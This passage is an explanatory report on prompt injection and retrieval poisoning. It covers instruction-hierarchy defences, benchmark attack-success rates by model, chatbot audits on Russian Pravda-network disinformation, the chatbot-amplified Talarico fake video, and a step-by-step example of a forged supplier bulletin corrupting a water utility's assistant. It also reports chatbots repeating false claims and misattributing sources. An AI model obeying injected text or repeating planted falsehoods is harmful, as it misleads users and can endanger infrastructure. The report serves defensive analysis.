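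Developers can also train a model to rank instructions by source, which is called an instruction hierarchy. The model should put the developer's rules first and the user's requests second, and should not follow instructions in retrieved documents. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) similarly trains models to read a marked block of data without executing anything in it, then tests them with malicious instructions planted in the data and in tool responses. This training teaches the model to treat the marker as more than punctuation.

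Handling instructions in retrieved text correctly is still hard, because ordinary documents are full of legitimate ones. A drug leaflet may say "check kidney function before prescribing". A clinic's AI assistant should pass that on to the nurse, not ignore it as an attack or try to carry out the check itself. Even strong training only makes a model likely to handle such instructions correctly, and an unusual text may still cause it to fail.

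A stricter approach takes the decision away from the model. The *Lifecycle* survey describes external policy engines, programs outside the model that determine which content may authorise an action. For the nurse's question, such a program might allow the assistant only to search the archive and write a reply. If a leaflet contains an instruction to email a patient's file, the model may try to follow it, but the program blocks the email. Information-flow controls work similarly. They track where data came from and can stop private data from leaving once untrusted text has entered the conversation.

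These designs protect an assistant's actions better than its answers. A hidden instruction to double the dose can work through the reply alone, and the assistant must be free to write replies. The designs also make a system less useful for some jobs. Someone who asks an agent to "deal with the requests in my inbox" wants the emails to determine what the agent does, so a program that prevents this can't do the task. The survey's goal is a model that can learn from untrusted text without letting that text change its goals, its permissions or the rules for its tools.

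*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) cites studies in which researchers weakened many published defences, including some based on special training, by tailoring their attacks to each one. OpenAI has acknowledged that prompt injection probably can't be eliminated entirely, according to The Decoder's *Some "Summarize with AI" buttons are secretly injecting ads*.

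### How often current models follow injected instructions

PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* benchmark covers models released as recently as November 2026. It places attacks inside long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. The attacks aim to steal data, install ransomware or make unauthorised changes to a system. Across the first 21 models tested, 34.9% of attacks succeeded. The table shows a selection of the results.

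| Model | Developer | Attack success rate | Margin (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 2.4% | ±2.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 4.3% | ±2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 7.6% | ±3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Muse Wonder | Meta | 15.2% | ±5.1 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 31.4% | ±6.6 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 50.0% | ±7.1 |
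| Grok 4.5 | xAI | 91.4% | ±4.0 |

PromptArmor sells AI security and built its attacks to succeed against the strongest models, so these rates don't measure the chance that an ordinary malicious email will work. They are more useful for comparing models. The choice of model can make a very large difference, though the margins of error are too wide to separate models with similar rates, such as the two Gemini models. Newer versions are not always safer. Grok improved greatly between versions 4.5 and 4.7, but Kimi K3.1 Pro followed injected instructions considerably more often than Kimi K3.

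The developers' own results also show progress. In September 2026, Anthropic called Claude Fable 5.1 its most robust model yet on an external injection benchmark. Its injection tests partly reflect the product around the model, because an older model may answer when a safety filter blocks a request. In *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, Cross (2026) reported October scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol of 99.99% against direct injection, where the attacker addresses the model itself, and 97.13% against indirect injection. If these scores are shares of test cases, the model failed about one direct case in 10,000 and one indirect case in 35. At the indirect rate, a malicious email that reached a thousand assistants would succeed with about 29, assuming it was as effective as the test attacks.

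An attacker who can try again does better still. Older Claude models provide the clearest figures. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported that strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If each attempt had the same independent chance q of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be

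1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With q = 0.047, that gives 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred. The measured rates are lower, which suggests that some of the test's targets resist almost every attempt while others fail within a few.

Whether injected instructions succeed also depends on the setting. VentureBeat reported that in February 2026 tests of Claude Opus 4.6, none of 200 attempts succeeded in a constrained coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate had reached 78.6% without additional safeguards and 57.1% with them.

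## Are foreign states changing what chatbots say about the news?

A government can try to change what chatbots tell people about the news by publishing false stories on the open web, where the chatbots' own searches may find them. This doesn't require hidden instructions or access to a private archive. Russia-linked groups publish such stories in very large numbers, and in October 2026 several AI products repeated one of them within a day. It is harder to say how often this happens. Auditors have found that chatbots repeat false claims in anywhere from 5% to more than a third of answers, and much of the difference comes from what the auditors asked and how they counted.

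### A news network with few readers

The Pravda network (the name is Russian for "truth") is a group of websites that pose as news outlets and republish pro-Kremlin material. In March 2025, Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* reported that NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods, had counted 150 sites in the network, covering 49 countries in dozens of languages. About 40 were Russian-language sites with domain names that refer to regions of Ukraine. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, put the network's output at more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, or nearly 10,000 a day. In 2026, Decode39 put the network's size at nearly 300 sites.

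The sites produce no original reporting. They copy from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers and rely heavily on machine translation. NewsGuard found at least 207 provably false claims on them. The individual sites attract little traffic, according to The Ukrainian Week.

That mismatch between output and readership led researchers to suspect that the material was meant for machines. The American Sunlight Project argued this in February 2025, and NewsGuard took up the argument a month later. NewsGuard also cited a talk in Moscow by John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive turned propagandist, who told Russian officials that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI."

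The evidence is circumstantial. Dougan's remark shows that a propagandist in Moscow had the idea, but NewsGuard associates him with a different Russian operation, Storm-1516. An extra article also costs almost nothing with machine translation, so the operators may not care how few people read each one. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025), a joint investigation with the Finnish company CheckFirst, suggests that the sites can also be used to carry material from the sanctioned Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik to places where those outlets are restricted.

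Links to the network have reached Wikipedia, which developers use to train models and chatbots retrieve when answering questions. DFRLab and CheckFirst found 1,907 such links on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages. Almost four fifths were in the Russian and Ukrainian editions, and the English edition had 133. But a link doesn't show that the article repeats a falsehood. Many of these pages were biographies or accounts of local politics, and most of the links led to the network's oldest site, which covers Crimea. Users who cited the network in Community Notes, the corrections under posts on X, mostly did so to debunk it.

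The investigators also tested whether ChatGPT, Copilot, Perplexity and Gemini would warn users about the network. None did, even though their sources pointed to reports that exposed it.

### What the auditors found

In its March 2025 audit, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots, including ChatGPT-4o, Grok and Meta AI, on 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread. It asked about each claim as an innocent user, as someone who already believed it, and as someone trying to spread it, which produced 450 answers. The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots* reports that the chatbots repeated the false claim in 33.5% of cases, identified it as disinformation in 48.2%, and did neither in 18.2%. United24 Media reported that all ten chatbots repeated some of the disinformation and that seven cited specific Pravda articles as sources.

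In April, researchers from universities in Britain and Switzerland ran a smaller test to find out why chatbots repeat such claims. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. Five came from NewsGuard's report, three dealt with broad claims that reputable media had widely debunked, and five closely followed stories on Pravda sites that were too obscure for anyone to have debunked. Because a chatbot may answer the same question differently each time, the researchers asked each chatbot every question four times in Manchester and four in Bern, which gave 416 answers.

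Only 21 of the 416 answers, or 5%, supported the false claim, and Gemini's error rate implies that it gave about 14 of those 21. Links to Pravda sites appeared in 34 answers, almost all from Copilot, but only four of these used the link to support the claim. Of the other 30, about two thirds said that the claim was unverified or connected it with disinformation. The rest treated the Pravda site as one source among "conflicting reports", which gives it undeserved credibility. The 416 answers came from just 13 questions, each asked 32 times, so a different set of questions could have produced a quite different percentage.

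NewsGuard also regularly audits chatbots on false claims in the news, whoever spread them. Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports a false information rate of 35% for August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same year, the share of questions that chatbots declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. NewsGuard attributes both changes to web search. A chatbot that once said its knowledge ended on a certain date now searches the web and may find a propaganda site.

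The headline omits the rise in accurate answers, from 51% to 65%, assuming that every answer that was neither false nor a refusal was accurate. The 31 points of refusals became 17 more points of false answers and 14 more points of accurate ones. Among the questions that chatbots did answer, the false share rose from 26% to 35%, a good deal less than a doubling. NewsGuard also used different claims each time. In January 2026, it tested 11 chatbots on ten new claims for its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), and the rate of false answers was just over 28%.

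*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* describes a test that the American broadcaster NPR ran with NewsGuard in mid-July 2026. NewsGuard supplied 15 false claims that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. For each claim, the researchers wrote one neutral question, such as "did this happen?", and one that assumed the claim was true, such as "why did this happen?". They put these 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with web access. NPR judged the answers against NewsGuard's fact-checks.

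On average, the chatbots debunked the claims about three quarters of the time. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had actually shelled. All six chatbots and Google's AI summary rejected the premise.

NPR also compared the chatbots with ordinary search engines, counting only the worst failures. A chatbot failed if it didn't challenge the false claim at all. A search engine failed if every relevant link on its first page repeated the claim uncritically. The chatbots failed less often, even though a search engine needed only one sound link to pass. They cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites about as often as the search engines listed them, so they probably did better because of how they weighed their sources rather than because they found more reliable ones. Claude was a partial exception, as state-aligned sources appeared more often in the answers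 where it failed.

The AI summaries above search results failed more often than the links below them. Google's summary appeared for 27 of the 30 questions and debunked most of the claims. Bing's appeared for fewer than half of the questions and failed to debunk most of the claims it addressed, though fewer than 15 summaries give only a rough result. DuckDuckGo's performance fell between the two. These failures matter because people see the summaries without choosing to ask an AI, and Google's users cannot opt out.

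| Audit | Questions asked | Chatbots | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 Pravda claims, each worded three ways | 10 | 33.5% repeated the claim |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 questions on Kremlin claims, 10 of them narrow | 4 | 5% supported the claim |
| NewsGuard, August 2025 | False claims in the news | 10 | 35% repeated the claim |
| NewsGuard, January 2026 | 10 false claims in the news | 11 | Over 28% repeated the claim |
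| NPR and NewsGuard, July 2026 | 15 state-backed claims, each worded two ways | 6 | About 25% did not fully debunk the claim |

### Why the rates differ

Improvements in the chatbots can't explain the gap between 33% and 5%. Alyukov and colleagues ran their test on 22 April 2025, a month after NewsGuard published its audit, and both studies tested ChatGPT-4o.

An audit's headline rate depends partly on which questions the auditors pick, because chatbots do much worse on some subjects than on others. The Insider reported on a study by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, which found that chatbots cited Russian sources in 28.5% of answers about conscription in Ukraine and perceptions of NATO, but in 10% or fewer of answers about war crimes or refugees.

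The results also depend on how the questions are worded. In the same study, ChatGPT cited Russian sources almost three times as often when the question had a manipulative slant as when it was neutral. A third of NewsGuard's prompts in March 2025 imitated someone trying to spread the falsehood, and Alyukov and colleagues object that its prompts were obscure and designed to get around safety filters. A malicious user might well write prompts like these, but most people who want to know what happened in Ukraine wouldn't, so a rate that includes such prompts overstates the risk to ordinary readers.

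Failure rates also depend on how mixed answers and refusals are counted. NPR counted an answer as a debunk only if it opened with a correct yes or no (or challenged the premise), analysed the claim or its sources accurately, and reached the right conclusion. It classed all other answers as failures or "muddled". By that rule, the 18.2% of answers in March 2025 that neither repeated nor debunked the claim would also be failures, and NewsGuard's figure would be 52% instead of 33%. *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reports that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53% of the time, against 24% for ten Western ones, mainly because the Chinese chatbots often declined to answer. Someone who gets no answer hasn't learned anything false, though they remain uninformed.

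Over longer periods, newer models have become better at resisting propaganda. The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?* describes a benchmark that the Institute of the Estonian Language released in 2026. It tests 60 models with 75 questions on 14 propaganda narratives, in three languages and with neutral, biased and manipulative wordings. The best model from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku, averaged 73.1, which would put it in the bottom third of the models released in 2026, according to *These LLMs are the best at resisting Russian propaganda* (2026). GPT-5.4 averaged 88.9. Progress has been uneven, and the newest model from the French company Mistral ranked in the bottom third. The order at the top may be biased, because the institute used a Claude model to grade the answers and Claude models took the first places, although disinformation experts checked the grader.

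Google disputes NPR's method. Its spokesperson said that many of the "failed" responses gave useful context and links, and that the questions were rare and unlike normal use. The point about context somewhat weakens the three-quarters figure, since NPR gave no credit for partly correct answers. It matters less for the comparison with search engines, where NPR counted only answers that never challenged the claim.

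An answer from Meta AI shows why NPR was strict. Asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in France had stayed there illegally, Meta AI attributed the claim to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never reported it. The real source was a video impersonating the magazine. Meta AI didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it couldn't find official confirmation. A reader who stopped after the first paragraph would have believed the story and credited it to a reputable publication.

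Google is right that the questions are unusual. All these audits estimate how often a chatbot fails when someone asks about a known falsehood, but not how often people ask about one. Alyukov and colleagues similarly say that the user has to ask a very specific question about a poorly covered subject, and that the chatbot's safeguards then have to fail. Figures on actual use are scarce. Espreso reported research showing that chatbots sent at least 300,000 visits to eight Kremlin-linked sites, including RT and Sputnik, in the last quarter of 2025. Those visits were a small part of the sites' traffic, and the fact that someone followed a link doesn't show that the chatbot had told them anything false.

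NewsGuard has a business interest in the subject. It rates news sources, keeps a trademarked database of false claims in a format that AI systems can process, and asks readers of its reports to get in touch about working with it. High failure rates make these services look more necessary. That isn't a reason to dismiss its numbers, but it gives outsiders more need to see all the questions and the coding rules, which Alyukov and colleagues say the March 2025 report didn't provide. NPR judged the July 2026 answers itself, and the result was fairly reassuring.

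### Other languages and other wars

The tests by NPR and by Alyukov and colleagues were in English, which probably has more fact-checks and reputable reporting than any other language. Several smaller studies suggest that chatbots are less reliable in other languages.

*Russia's war in Ukraine* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports on a January 2026 study by Policy Genome, a research project, which asked six chatbots seven questions about the war. The Western chatbots were generally reliable. DeepSeek, from China, mostly gave fully or partly accurate answers in English and Ukrainian, but in Russian it endorsed Kremlin propaganda in 29% of cases and gave misleading facts in another 14%. With seven questions, those figures presumably represent two answers and one answer. The study is a reason to test more in Russian, but seven questions are too few to measure the size of the difference between languages.

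The Western chatbots had a milder fault that most audits wouldn't count as a failure. When asked who provoked the conflict, Grok replied that the question was "highly contentious" and that the answer depended on one's perspective. Policy Genome calls this false balance, because a neutral tone can make a propaganda claim look like one of two respectable positions.

Alice, the chatbot of the Russian company Yandex, mostly repeated the Kremlin's position when answering in Russian. When the researchers asked it in English whether Russia's massacre of civilians in Bucha was staged, it began with a correct answer, then replaced it with a statement that it couldn't respond. Yandex was censoring its own product, under a state that controls what the company may publish, so nobody had to plant a document to change the chatbot's answers.

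Re:Baltica's *Experiment* (2025) put four questions containing Kremlin messages to five free chatbots in Latvian and Russian. Grok relied on Kremlin sources most often, and Gemini was the most neutral. But that spring, Alyukov and colleagues had found that Gemini did worst of the four chatbots they tested. These tests are too small to rank products, and a ranking in one language may not hold in another.

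A state can also influence what chatbots say in its own language without targeting them. In a study in *Nature* cited by NPR, researchers asked models about China's government and leaders and got more positive answers in Chinese than in English. They found the same pattern for other countries with little media freedom. This is probably because models learn a language from what people publish in it, and the governments of these countries decide much of what people may publish.

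In 2026, NewsGuard tested Mistral's Le Chat on state-sponsored falsehoods about that year's war between the US and Iran, and the chatbot repeated them half the time. NewsGuard had by then identified 106 false claims about the war. In another audit that year, it asked Claude about pro-Kremlin falsehoods in the way a typical user would. Claude repeated 15% of them, citing Russian state-affiliated media every time. One of the claims was that Human Rights Watch had reported 450 Ukrainians dying every month while trying to cross a river into Hungary to avoid the draft. Decode39 reported that eleven Pravda sites had amplified the story. Ukrainian officials put the number of deaths at 70 across all of the country's borders since February 2022. In July, Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026) reported that researchers were still finding material from sanctioned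 Russian media in chatbots' answers.

### Grooming or data voids?

NewsGuard explained its March 2025 results by LLM grooming. Alyukov and colleagues think that data voids explain most of what auditors have found.

If chatbots repeat Pravda's claims because millions of articles changed what models learned in training, the claims should turn up in answers on all sorts of subjects, including well-covered ones, even when the chatbot doesn't search. If data voids are the cause, the claims should appear only where a search finds little else, and fade once reputable outlets cover the subject.

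Alyukov and colleagues found that 14 of the 34 answers with Pravda links were responses to NewsGuard's very specific questions. The other 20 were responses to the researchers' own questions about obscure Pravda stories, such as claims about biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia. None of the 96 answers about the three widely debunked claims linked to Pravda. The association between specific questions and Pravda sources remained statistically significant after they controlled for the chatbot and the location. Data voids would produce this pattern. As in the clinic example, a Pravda page reaches the top k for such a specific question because almost no other pages match it.

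The evidence against an effect on training is weaker. Links in an answer normally come from a search, so counting them shows what a chatbot retrieved but very little about what the model had learned. A model that had learned a false claim in training could repeat it without a link. Of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, 17 didn't use a Pravda link as support. Those 17 may have been based on other websites, the model's training or a guess, and the link counts don't show which.

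The explanations are also compatible. A data void is a state of the web, and grooming is a tactic that works best where there is one. The people doing the grooming can also create the void themselves. If someone invents a detailed story about a laboratory in Armenia, no reputable outlet will have covered it, because it didn't happen. The BBC reporter's hot-dog contest worked for the same reason. Alyukov and colleagues grant that some data voids may be artificial, which weakens the contrast in their title, but they don't pursue the point. NewsGuard has also moved some way towards their view. Its co-chief executive, Crovitz, argued in *‘Data Voids’ Cause AI Models to Spread Russian Disinformation* that misinformation sources are often the only news that AI models can access.

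Some of the disagreement is about what "grooming" means. Alyukov and colleagues use the word mainly for attacks on training data. NewsGuard's description also covered false pages that a chatbot finds through a search engine, so by that definition, filling a data void with Pravda articles is grooming.

It is still disputed whether 3.6 million articles achieve more than a handful would. In a data void, one page can be enough. Volume would matter if it helped false pages crowd out good ones in search results or changed what models learn, and there is some evidence for both. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, has found in a working paper that AI tools are inaccurate more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce, according to NPR. Wack and others also found that fact-checking articles may greatly improve a model's answers once they enter its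 training data. If true articles can change a model's answers this way, false ones presumably can too, and the *Nature* study of answers in Chinese points in the same direction. But none of the audits shows that Pravda's articles have had this effect on any particular model.

Alyukov and colleagues are also cautious because alarm about disinformation can make people distrust accurate news as well, and because the people running Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence, partly to justify their budgets. Dougan's talk to Russian officials about changing "worldwide AI" may have been a sales pitch.

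### The Talarico video

On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, an account on X posted a fake video about James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for the US Senate. In it, a supposed former pupil falsely accused Talarico of sexually assaulting him in 2012, when Talarico taught at a middle school in San Antonio. More than 850,000 people viewed the video in its first day, before X suspended the account, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*.

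The account used the name of a real former pupil. Lead Stories reached him by phone on 21 October (*Fact Check*, 2026). He said he wasn't the man in the video. He also said Talarico had never abused him and had been a great teacher. He thought someone had made the video from pictures and posts on his Facebook page. A detection tool rated the two clips in the post 99.1% and 99.8% likely to be AI-generated. Such tools can mistake genuine footage for fake, so his denial is the better evidence.

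Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, and other researchers connected the video to Storm-1516, which had spread a similar false accusation against Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice-president, in 2024. This attribution is likely but not proven. In *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026), an Associated Press report published by MPR News, Darren Linvill of Clemson University said the accounts sharing the new material had also shared earlier Storm-1516 videos. The Russian embassy in Washington didn't respond to the Associated Press and has denied interfering in US elections in the past.

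Almost 24 hours after the video appeared, NewsGuard asked AI products whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. Gemini, Copilot and Google's AI summary all repeated the false accusation, and the pages the summary cited didn't mention it. An accusation did exist by then, so "yes" was technically true, but it was badly misleading unless the chatbot added that the accusation came from an unverified post and that no reputable outlet had confirmed it.

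A day is too short for a video to become part of a model's training, so the products almost certainly found the claim through search. They would have found little to contradict it, since Lead Stories searched Google News and Yahoo News on 21 October and found no reports about it from established outlets. With so little competing coverage, the claim could reach the products' answers without millions of articles like the Pravda network's. Breaking news often creates this kind of gap, because checking an accusation takes a reporter much longer than posting one.

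Jessica Brandt, who wrote the Council on Foreign Relations article and once directed the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, considers it unclear whether Storm-1516 was targeting language models or benefited from them incidentally. She argues that the claim carried more authority as a chatbot's answer than as a post. That is plausible, but the article doesn't say how many people asked a chatbot about Talarico or how many believed the answer. The only measure of the story's reach is still the 850,000 views on X.

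Before Moldova's election in September 2025, NewsGuard had reported an earlier case in which a Storm-1516 campaign drew 17 million views on X and reached AI models. A month before the Talarico video, Google and Microsoft had announced safeguards for the US midterms, and Microsoft had acknowledged that election information "changes quickly and can be incomplete". Neither company replied to NewsGuard's questions about the Talarico case.

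Copies of the video were still online on 27 October, some with hundreds of shares. By then, a chatbot that searched for the story could also find the fact-checks by Lead Stories and NewsGuard, which didn't exist when voters might first have asked about it.

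## What could manipulated retrieval do inside a utility or a government office?

A false number in a workplace assistant's answer may lead an engineer to change a pump setting, so the effects can go beyond those of a chatbot's false accusation that leaves a voter misinformed. Whether harm follows depends mainly on the checks between the answer and the pump. A utility usually has many, including other staff, approval procedures and sensors that work independently of the documents the assistant retrieves. An office that gives advice or writes policy has fewer such checks because its product is text.

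### How close language models get to the equipment

Engineers often describe industrial networks with the Purdue Model, which sorts systems into levels by their distance from the physical process. In December 2025, the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, joined partners from five other countries in issuing guidance on AI in operational technology (OT). They used the Purdue Model to show where operators of critical infrastructure use AI or might use it.

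| Level | What is there | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and other field devices | Supplying data to train predictive models |
| 1 | Controllers for one machine or process | Small predictive models that detect anomalies or balance loads |
| 2 | Control systems and operators' screens for one process or line | Predictive models that give early warning of equipment faults |
| 3 | Systems that supervise a whole site | Predicting maintenance needs, advising operators |
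| 4 and 5 | Office and business networks | Language models and agents that support business processes, analysis of exported OT data |

The AI at levels 0 to 3 consists mostly of predictive models, which use measurements such as a motor's vibration to estimate, for example, the chance of a breakdown. These models retrieve no documents, so a forged bulletin can't mislead them, although someone could still corrupt their measurements. Language models are mostly at levels 4 and 5.

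A planted document therefore usually enters far from the equipment. It can still affect the equipment because people carry information between the levels. For example, a technician may look up a procedure on the office network and then follow it on the machine. This division is typical but not universal, since operators may use AI advice at level 3 and suppliers increasingly build AI into their devices. CISA and ASD's ACSC write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT.

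### Who writes the documents and who acts on the answers

Diablo Canyon, California's last working nuclear power plant, uses an AI document search tool called Neutron. Nellis, in *California's only nuclear plant to use AI*, put the plant's archive at about 9,000 procedures and 9 million documents, many of them scanned from paper or microfiche. According to The Markup's *For the First Time, Artificial Intelligence is Being Used* (2025), Neutron runs on computers at the plant without cloud access, and the plant's owner, PG&E, planned to add RAG when it opened the internal documents to the tool. Business Insider's *California's last nuclear power plant has turned to AI* (2026) reported that all 1,300 workers could use Neutron by the autumn of 2025. PG&E said that gathering the paperwork for a safety valve investigation would once have taken a team of 12 about 180 days, but that the same size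 team could do it within 40 days using Neutron.

None of these articles describes who may add or change files. An outsider would presumably have to get a forgery past the staff who maintain the plant's records, which is much harder than publishing a web page. Once a forgery is inside, the size of the archive offers little protection, because only a few of the 9 million documents may concern a particular valve. A question about that valve could then resemble the clinic's question about a rare drug.

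Engineering, maintenance and operations staff act on Neutron's search results. PG&E calls the tool a "copilot", not a decision-maker. In February 2026, Richard McWhorter, a consultant to Diablo Canyon's independent safety committee, told the committee that people still make the decisions and check that the information is correct, according to KCBX's *PG&E reports on Diablo Canyon's future to an independent safety committee* (2026). McWhorter saw no significant safety concerns but recommended frequent reviews. Trey Lauderdale, whose company Atomic Canyon built Neutron, has argued that AI search isn't risky because workers can go back to the old way of searching if the tool finds nothing. That fallback works for failures the worker notices. A worker who finds a plausible but altered document has no reason to keep looking, and if they check Neutron's summary against that document, the two will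 agree.

Outsiders have a more direct way into the archive of the California Independent System Operator, which manages most of the state's grid and coordinates reliability across much of the western US. Its AI tool, Genie, helps staff review requests to take power lines and generators out of service. Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan describe a RAG design that draws on past requests, operating procedures and public price data in *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*. Transmission owners, power producers and utilities submit the requests, and Genie also processes the attached free-text notes, according to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*. These are known companies, but an attacker who took over an account at one of them might get text to the model without breaking into the grid operator. A false note could make a risky outage look routine, or contain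 instructions for the model.

Genie is now in daily use. Khuhro, in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, reports that each night it analyses more than 500 requests for the next day in under eight minutes. Reviewing a day's outages takes roughly 40 hours of staff time. Khuhro is an executive at OATI, the company that built Genie, and stresses that reviewers see the evidence and make the final decision. Genie saves reviewers little time if they still study every request closely, but if they concentrate on the requests it flags, a manipulated request that it fails to flag may get less attention than before. The grid operator's engineers also run simulations of the grid, which misleading text cannot influence. These would catch a dangerous outage if the technical data in the request were correct.

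GOV.UK Chat, the British government's chatbot, answers the public's questions directly. In *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026), the Government Digital Service, which runs the chatbot, announced its launch in the GOV.UK app in May 2026 as an alternative to searching 80,000 pages of guidance. In the weeks after a quiet release in March, more than 7,800 people asked it over 15,000 questions, most often about tax, driving and transport, and benefits. A wrong answer could lead someone to miss a deadline or fail to claim money they were due.

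*Developing GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service, 2026) says the chatbot uses only guidance published on GOV.UK and favours authoritative, current pages. An attacker therefore couldn't mislead it by planting pages on the open web, as has worked against other chatbots, and would have to get into a publisher's account or persuade an official to publish something false. The developers test whether answers follow the retrieved pages and verify facts against GOV.UK, so an answer copied from an altered page would pass. The user guide, *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025), recommends double-checking answers through the links provided, but those would lead to the same altered page. The best protection may be that officials and citizens also use these public pages every day without the chatbot, so somebody would probably notice a wrong tax deadline quickly.

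Intelligence agencies are in a harder position because adversaries wrote some of what they collect. *AI Collaboration & Partnership* (2025), an issue of the US National Security Agency journal The Next Wave, describes two RAG prototypes. One goes through a government document line by line, retrieves the relevant classification rules and proposes how secret each line should be. The government writes those rules, so an attacker would need inside access, but an altered rule could make a secret line look safe to release. The other prototype answers analysts' questions from a large set of documents. It did well when one document held the answer, such as the departure time of a flight, but struggled when it had to combine many. A single forged document could therefore be enough to mislead it on the questions it handles best.

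The researchers also compared the claims in the generated text with the retrieved documents. As with GOV.UK Chat, this comparison can reveal a claim the model invented but not one it copied from a forged document.

These two systems are prototypes, but US analysts already use other AI tools. According to *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity* (George, 2026), thousands of analysts across 18 agencies use Osiris, a CIA tool for analysing open sources. Open sources are publicly available material, so a foreign government can add to them by publishing. Osiris's exposure to such manipulation depends on how it selects and weighs its sources, which George's article doesn't cover.

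### An altered bulletin at a water utility

In this invented example, a water utility has a maintenance assistant that answers from manuals, past work orders and suppliers' bulletins. One bulletin says that a large pump should shut down if a bearing reaches 90 °C. An attacker makes a copy that says 120 °C. For the altered copy to leave anyone without water, all of the following must happen.

1. The altered bulletin gets into the archive. The attacker might email it in the supplier's name or replace the file on the supplier's website. Staff could stop it by confirming each new bulletin with a known contact at the supplier.
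2. The assistant retrieves it. This is likely, because few documents discuss the bearings of one model of pump. The search would probably also return the pump's manual, which gives the correct limit.
3. The model answers 120. If the bulletin presents its figure as an update, the model may prefer it to the manual. An assistant that reported the disagreement would put the technician on guard.
4. The technician believes the answer. Opening the cited bulletin doesn't help, since it contains the same false figure. Experience might help, or a call to the supplier.
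5. Somebody changes the shutdown setting. The assistant is on the business network and can't reach the pump's controller, so a person has to make the change. Many workplaces would require a second engineer to approve it, and that engineer might look up the limit elsewhere.
6. The bearing overheats. A wrong limit doesn't heat anything, so the pump runs normally until it develops a real fault, perhaps months later. Good maintenance may prevent the fault.
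7. Nothing else stops the pump in time. A separate vibration sensor could shut it down, or an operator could hear that something was wrong. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend training staff to check AI output against other sensors and their own senses.
8. The utility can't manage without the pump. If it has a spare, or enough water in its tanks, it faces a repair bill and its customers notice nothing.

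The chance of harm is the product of the chances of these steps, each taken on the condition that the earlier ones have happened:

Pr(harm) = Pr(1) × Pr(2 | 1) × Pr(3 | 1, 2) × … × Pr(8 | 1, …, 7)

The product of eight numbers below one is often very small, but the conditions matter because one cause can defeat several checks at once. Suppose the utility has six checks and each misses one forgery in five. If they fail independently, a forgery gets past all six with probability 0.2⁶, or 1 in 15,625. But suppose three of the checks are people who look up the limit in the same archive. If one is fooled, all three are, so they count as one check. The probability rises to 0.2⁴, or 1 in 625, which is 25 times higher.

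Small utilities may have few independent checks. OpenMined's *Moving Fast Doesn't Have to Break Things* points out that operators of critical infrastructure include one-person local water authorities. At such an authority, the same person files the bulletin, reads the assistant's answer and changes the setting. Automation can similarly reduce checks at a large utility. If the assistant were an agent with permission to adjust the controller, it could apply the false number without a technician or an engineer approving it first.

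Interrupting the service would take fewer steps than damaging the pump. If the altered bulletin gave a limit of 60 °C and the bearing normally ran hotter, the pump would shut down even though nothing was wrong with it. The attacker wouldn't have to wait for a fault, and the vibration sensor wouldn't help because the pump would already have stopped. But the staff would notice at once and could trace the problem to the setting they had just changed. The higher limit would be harder to use to cause harm, but it could stay hidden for months.

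An outdated bulletin could start the same chain of events, so checks on settings are worth having even if nobody ever attacks the archive.

No published account of Neutron, Genie or GOV.UK Chat describes a confirmed case of someone harming the service by planting a document. That is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because much of the information comes from the operators and their suppliers, and a forged bulletin can easily be mistaken for an outdated one. The manipulation that NewsGuard and Microsoft documented targeted news answers and product recommendations, while damage to a utility through its documents is so far hypothetical.

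### False references in official documents

Errors in a policy document don't cause a visible fault, as wrong settings can when they make a pump overheat, so the institution depends on reviewers to catch them. George describes three cases between May 2025 and April 2026 in which official documents contained false references, apparently because someone had used AI to write or edit them.

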